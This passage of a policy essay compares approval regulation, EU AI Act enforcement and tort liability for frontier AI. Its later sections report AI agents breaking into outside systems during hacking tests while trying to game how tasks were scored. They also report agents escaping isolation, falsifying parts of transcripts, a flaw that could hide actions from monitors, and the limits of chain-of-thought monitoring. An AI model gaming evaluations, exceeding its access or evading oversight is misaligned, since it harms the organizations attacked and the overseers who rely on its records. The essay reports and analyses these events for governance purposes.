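Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They warn that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the harms are deeply uncertain, the product is hard to define, and many different parties are involved in building and using a model.

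A drug trial has an *endpoint*, the result the company chooses in advance as the measure of the drug, such as how many patients are alive after five years. Frontier AI has no settled endpoints. A test of hacking ability produces a score, but nobody knows how to convert it into expected damage.

Rare harms are hard to rule out for both drugs and AI models. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a model that completes 10,000 test runs without escaping could still escape in up to 3 runs out of 10,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could escape up to 300 times a day. A test run costs much less than enrolling a patient, so an agency could demand far more of them. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, and a model that recognises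 a test may behave better than usual.

Unlike a pill, whose chemistry stays the same, an AI model can also change after approval. Its developer may retrain it every few weeks, so an agency, like an auditor, would have to decide which updates need a new check. Other companies build the model into products that the agency has never seen.

The most serious difference between AI and drugs is that AI can do harm before its developer applies to release it. A drug that is still in the laboratory poses little danger to the public, and the volunteers who first take it have consented. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack. The FDA controls drug trials as well as sales. An AI agency could similarly require developers to get permission before connecting a powerful new agent to the internet or letting their own staff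 rely on it.

Requiring approval makes the most sense for open models. Nobody can recall an open model the way a company can recall a drug found to have a dangerous side effect, so the last effective check is the one before release.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have more practice with products that change. An aircraft maker needs a certificate for each design, another for its production system, and one for each aircraft. Small design changes go through a simpler procedure than changes that could affect safety. If a fault appears later, the US Federal Aviation Administration can order every owner of that type of aircraft to fix it. An AI agency could sort model updates the same way, though engineers know much more about how a new wing part affects a plane than about how retraining affects a model. Certification can also fail. The agency let Boeing's own employees do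 much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Nuclear regulators address harm that can occur before release by starting oversight earlier. In the United States, a company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it, and government inspectors work at each plant. The AI equivalent would be requiring a licence to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Licensing is slow, though. Southern Company applied in 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia and received the licences in 2012. That four-year wait was longer than the time between ChatGPT's launch and the events of autumn 2026.

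### What the European Commission can do

The EU has the strongest powers over frontier models that any authority has publicly begun to use, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. The AI Act covers any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, which gives Europeans some say over American and Chinese models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on sale. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

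The EU can demand information, test a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a start-up with €50 million.

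A fine may not be enough to deter a large developer. Suppose a €20 billion company can gain a head start worth €500 million by skipping a required test. If it sees a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine of €600 million, it expects to pay €150 million, far less than the head start is worth. The power to keep the model off the market is a better deterrent because it takes away the head start.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and all the access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would track what the testers do, so the company can't easily learn the test questions. When it chooses outside experts for the tests, it must consider whether they have had a contract with a developer in the previous 12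 months.

In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm. This is the closest the EU comes to approval before release, but the burden of proof is on the Commission. A model with unclear test results can go on sale unless the Commission finds a breach, whereas a drug with unclear results stays off the market.

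The same rules limit the Commission. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file, and it can challenge the fine in court. Beier and MacCarthy want similar limits in the United States. They call the export control power that Washington used against Anthropic's models in June "unfettered" and "opaque", and want Congress to hold it to the same standards as the rest of AI law. Companies that fear arbitrary government may therefore have reason to want an agency with written powers.

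### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

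According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organizations, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) cites this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not confirmed it independently. If the report is right, it supports the case for binding powers, because two companies willing to cooperate still did not volunteer what the regulator needed.

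On 6 November the Commission questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, yet Brussels had still learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, which is one reason for an agency to test models and inspect safeguards itself. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

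Lawyers told Euronews that the Act might not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as a rule that covers only releases.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, corrective order or fine against a developer under these powers. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners urge the Commission to move faster, going from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to verify. Before its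 powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Four months is too short to call the law a failure. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, since April 2023. Südthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that it has issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than fines. Meta, for example, made it easier to report illegal content in return for the Commission ending one case. A similar pace would be a bigger problem for frontier AI, because a developer may have replaced a model long before the case about it ends.

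### Keeping the rules up to date

Buterin complained about SB 1047 that lawmakers write today's technology into rules that have to last for years. Supporters of agencies answer that a statute can set the duty and leave the method to someone who can change it more easily. Reich gives the example of digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Legislators can require watermarks, but engineers have to write the technical standard, and without their work the law would be "functionally inert".

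The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code is voluntary, so developers with a better method can use that instead if they can show that they comply with the Act. If a test of models' hacking abilities becomes too easy, evaluators can replace it and experts can revise the code without changing the duty to check for those abilities.

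The Commission can also change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new statute, so better training methods need not make the threshold obsolete. A panel of 60 independent experts, including Brundage, can warn the AI Office about new risks. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Legislators can still amend the statute when a new problem needs a new prohibition. A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

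Leaving the methods to others has drawbacks. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit checks, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late (The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). A broad duty such as "reduce systemic risk" also means a well-funded developer can argue for years about what counts as enough.

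Letting unelected experts decide how much testing is enough also weakens the argument from consent, because voters then have only indirect control over the risk they bear. A legislature can keep more control by dividing the work as Clark and Hadfield propose, and setting the acceptable level of harm itself. In the United States, Congress would need to say exactly which decisions it was leaving to the agency, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

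## The case for liability in the courts

An agency that tells developers how much to test has to know which precautions are worth their cost. Supporters of liability would instead let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm if they choose badly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calls the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

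Suppose an agent in testing has a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital group's network and doing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $20 million. A regulator might order an extra month of tests at a cost of $15 million. The developer's engineers may know that they could prevent the break-in by disconnecting one server, at a cost of $200,000. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it has a financial incentive to find the $200,000 fix, even if the regulator doesn't know about the server.

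Liability also suits people who trust neither regulators nor the companies. A victim can sue without waiting for an agency to act, and a court can order the developer to hand over internal documents. Hawley objects to letting AI companies help write the rules and to giving them an antitrust exemption, and liability requires neither.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the courts should lead in governing frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury, deals directly with the technology's core problem. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until the government regulates.

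### What a claimant has to prove

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the hospital group would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | A careful developer would have disconnected the server |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | The developer's agent did the damage |
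| Product liability | A defect or a missing warning caused the harm | A safer design was available, or the developer failed to warn of the danger |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for *negligence*, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The $200,000 fix costs far less than the $20 million expected loss, so skipping it would be negligent. But the hospital group would first have to learn about the server, probably from documents the developer would rather keep private.

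Under *strict liability*, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

Strict liability also affects whether a developer takes a risk at all. Suppose an experiment would earn the developer $3 million but, even after every reasonable precaution, carries an expected loss of $5 million to others. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead because the victims bear that loss, whereas strict liability would make the experiment unprofitable. But strict liability would also discourage some experiments that mostly benefit other people, because the developer would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

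Under *product liability* law, companies are strictly liable for manufacturing faults, but for design faults many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy are trying to show this in a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, and that she died soon after finishing it. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit that users cannot override, but make the guidance on medical advice less binding. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit that would have protected her. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it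 has since discontinued the model.

All three rules require proof of who caused the harm, which can be difficult with AI agents. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. If agents leave fewer clues, their victims may never learn whom to sue. Even if they do, the developer, the vendor that packaged the agent and the business that gave it passwords may blame one another.

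Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. A developer accused of negligence can still argue that it took reasonable care.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Since shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, the threat of a lawsuit is weakest just when the danger is greatest. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm:

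Expected harm: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion a year

Expected payment: $100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million a year

Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million in expected payments, so a developer that cared only about lawsuits would not buy it. Switching from negligence to strict liability would not help, because the developer would still have only $100 billion to lose.

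In Noema magazine, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The company would then have no financial reason to avoid decisions that could raise the death toll further.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens, while the developer can still pay. He would do this through a form of punitive damages, which are awarded on top of the victim's compensation. When a model causes a smaller accident, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe that the same conduct created.

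In the example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves an expected $900 million a year in harm that it never pays for. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident. If the court adds $9 billion in punitive damages on top of compensation for that accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $900 million a year. Its expected payments for the risk of disaster now equal the full $1 billion. If the $200 million safeguard halves the chance of both events, it saves the developer $500 million and is worth buying.

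ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an accident that might qualify. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger losses.

The developer might find it easier to prevent the small accidents than the disaster. If it cut the chance of a small accident to 5%, it would save $450 million a year in expected punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate warning signs this way. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one.

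The scheme also fails if small accidents are nearly as rare as disasters. With a 0.5% chance of a small accident, the punitive damages would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the developer is worth. Weil concedes that his proposal deters only the kinds of disaster that are associated with smaller, more likely accidents. If an AI system behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe, there would be no earlier accident for which courts could award punitive damages.

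American law would also have to change. Weil says it generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that such damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, that ratio would allow about $90 million, or 1% of what the example requires.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $900 million instead of $9 billion. A jury would have to make the kind of guess that supporters of liability did not want to leave to a regulator.

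### Compulsory insurance and a shared pool

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the developer in the example had to carry $300 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $300 million a year, because the insurer would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying the full sum. The developer would pay the premium whether or not a disaster happened, but could lower it by proving that it had reduced the risk.

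But perhaps no insurer would sell that much cover. OpenAI reportedly arranged $300 million, a thousandth of that amount. If the law requires insurance that no one offers, it effectively bans the model. Some supporters might welcome that, but insurers would then be deciding which models are too dangerous to build.

The American nuclear industry spreads large losses across all its operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total available is roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect all the plants.

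Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share a loss than the nuclear industry does. The six that signed the White House accord would each need to contribute about $2.7 billion to raise $16 billion, which would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion disaster. The nuclear law also caps the industry's liability at roughly the size of the pool and leaves Congress to decide how to handle the rest. A similar cap for AI would bring back the judgment-proof problem at a higher dollar amount. The nuclear pool works alongside a regulator that licenses every reactor, so it is poor evidence that liability can replace a regulator.

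### Lawsuits so far

Courts have shown some willingness to hold companies responsible for AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot, though the ruling concerned the company using the chatbot rather than its developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed but did not decide whether the company was liable.

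Another Florida case could test how far *Garcia* reaches. Victims' families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the judge agrees, the claimants will lose their product liability claims and have to rely on others, such as negligence, which depends heavily on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the revised claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

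Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, suing OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without permission, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

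LASST may struggle to show it has the right to sue, because California's unfair competition law generally requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The case shows a weakness in relying on victims to enforce the law. A victim may prefer to settle quietly or keep a good relationship with the developer, and the public then learns little about what went wrong.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", Dickinson Wright reports. If he succeeds, the judge will have created something close to a licensing system, and will have to decide which third parties can approve the guardrails and what they must check.

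### Bills to make suing easier

Three proposals in Congress would clarify or expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, which would settle OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not one. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers in federal court over design flaws, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, or unreasonable danger. Businesses that use AI could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

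Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The size of the setback would depend heavily on how courts define reasonable care. Courts would probably disagree for several years, and developers might hold back some useful products in the meantime. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the bill, so there are interested parties on both sides.

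The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, addresses the intent requirement in federal hacking law. It would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

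The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing for hacking ability. The threat of prison also deters some people who would not be deterred by a fine on a company that might go bankrupt. But a prosecutor would still have to convince a jury that the missing safeguard was reasonable to expect.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

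None of the three is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas of AI policy but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. Bills not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Attempts to limit liability

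Since 1996, Section 230 has generally shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, say the law is generally thought not to cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content. They think Section 230 helped create the modern internet but also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children, and they urge Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI.

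In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, including some on liability. Senator Ted Cruz championed the provision in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A narrower bill from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS reports that in return, developers would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. That information may help a doctor spot a bad recommendation, but the bill would not require developers to fix the weaknesses they disclose.

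Companies can also shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital that never signed those terms could still sue the provider, but the customer might have to bear the cost. The AI LEAD Act has a section restricting unfair limits on liability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). A draft bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would also make such limits unenforceable (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*).

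### What a safe harbour gives up

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for problems. An engineer's memo about a flaw may become the claimant's best evidence, so managers may prefer that nobody write it. Jurors also judge a precaution after seeing the accident it failed to prevent, which can make a sensible decision look careless. A safe harbour that protects developers who pass an audit gives them a reason to let outsiders examine their work before anyone gets hurt.

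But once the developer has its certificate, it has less reason to improve safety further. Suppose its engineers find a flaw the auditor missed. Fixing it would cost $5 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. A developer that could still lose a lawsuit gains $45 million from the repair, while one fully protected from liability loses $5 million.

The judgment-proof problem limits what a voluntary safe harbour can achieve. The developer worth $100 billion expects to pay $100 million a year for the risk of disaster, so full protection from those claims is worth at most $100 million a year to it. If the audit standard required $200 million of precautions, the developer would do better to refuse the audit and remain liable. Under Weil's punitive damages, the same protection would be worth up to $1 billion, so the standard could require ten times as much spending on precautions.

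A law could offer less protection by withdrawing the safe harbour from a developer that knew about a flaw and did not fix it, although that might again make engineers reluctant to look for flaws. California's SB 813, which treats an audit only as evidence, keeps most of the pressure on developers.

Another option is to protect audited developers only from punitive damages. The hospital group would still receive full compensation, and the developer would still have a financial reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But for catastrophic risks, Weil relies on punitive damages to make developers pay while they still can, so the audit would have to be good enough to replace those damages.

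## Whether safeguards and company promises hold under pressure

Audits, safe harbours and self-policing all leave developers running their own safeguards. These approaches protect the public only if the safeguards can contain the most capable models and developers keep their promises even when that means falling behind a rival. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, and both companies had to decide how much work to stop.

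### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. To keep the tests safe, OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Both forms of isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

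Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had a task that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In either case, the agents were trying to pass tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded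 this kind of rule-breaking, which became more common during one training run. A safeguard that looks only for malicious users would not catch this behavior.

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found a serious compromise of its own systems, took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed the hacking tests two days later.

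Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

The alerts worked better than the response to them. This may be hard to fix, because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day and ten are dangerous. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it also produces about 1,000 false alarms, so staff who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

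OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It has also tightened its isolation, extended monitoring to far more of its research, and begun building tools to stop a type of test across the company. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That last claim comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's remedies. When OpenAI later set its agents to attack its improved defences, the agents again found ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood also found new weaknesses in a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI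 said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organizations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor noticed until the review.

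The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real but kept going, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognized that its target was real, though it had already broken in by then. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, but cautions that three accidents are not a controlled experiment.

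Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and promised to monitor test records more closely and check contractors more strictly. It considers the incidents mainly operational failures because the models had false information about where they were. This explanation helps in deciding what to repair but offers little reassurance to the organizations affected.

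In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It obtained non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed billions of runs almost two months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts released to parliament. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

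| Incident | Date of breach | Developer knew its models were involved | Developer notified those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one | 30 July by Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |

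Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would give immediate notice of future breaches, add monitoring during training and review tests going back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report breaches.

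OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection but waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. It may have told Hugging Face sooner partly because Hugging Face had already announced its break-in. In another case, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

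Anthropic's case, by contrast, shows that a company can disclose promptly without a victim forcing it to. The two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, yet it contacted them within three days of identifying the incidents and published an account three days later. But OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic's search. Comparisons like this include only disclosed incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

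### Whether monitors can keep reading a model's reasoning

Much of OpenAI's new monitoring relies on a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. If an agent writes that it is about to attack a real company, a second model can read this and raise the alarm before the attack begins. Anthropic knows that Opus 4.7 recognized the real systems because the model wrote this in its chain of thought.

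This safeguard depends on models continuing to record what matters in a form monitors can understand. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If later models are harder still, the company will know less about their plans as they become capable of more damage. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July attack, though only on a small scale.

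OpenAI monitors more than a model's written reasoning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These investigators also check what the agent did, so they could still catch an agent that wrote nothing incriminating. But a monitor that detects a problem only after a suspicious action leaves less time to prevent harm.

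OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A developer with 120,000 chips could use 100,000 for the work and would need the other 20,000 for monitoring. A rival that skipped monitoring could use all 120,000 and do 20% more work. Competition will therefore put pressure on developers to drop even a safeguard that works perfectly, so its value depends partly on the developer's promise to keep using it.

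### How companies scored on earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on outside testing, the security of model weights and public reports on what models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 signatories had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

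The study is better evidence about companies' openness than about their safety. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, and an excellent document could earn a high score even if the company's staff were careless. OpenAI's high score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could contain its agents a year later. Still, outsiders cannot rely on a promise when the company gives them no way to check it, and the low scores show how often this happened.

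At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and others joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that had been published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%.

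These scores measure the written frameworks against a demanding standard, so they do not show how often companies broke their promises. More tellingly, companies generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development, so they could continue without breaking a promise.

### What Anthropic took out of its safety policy

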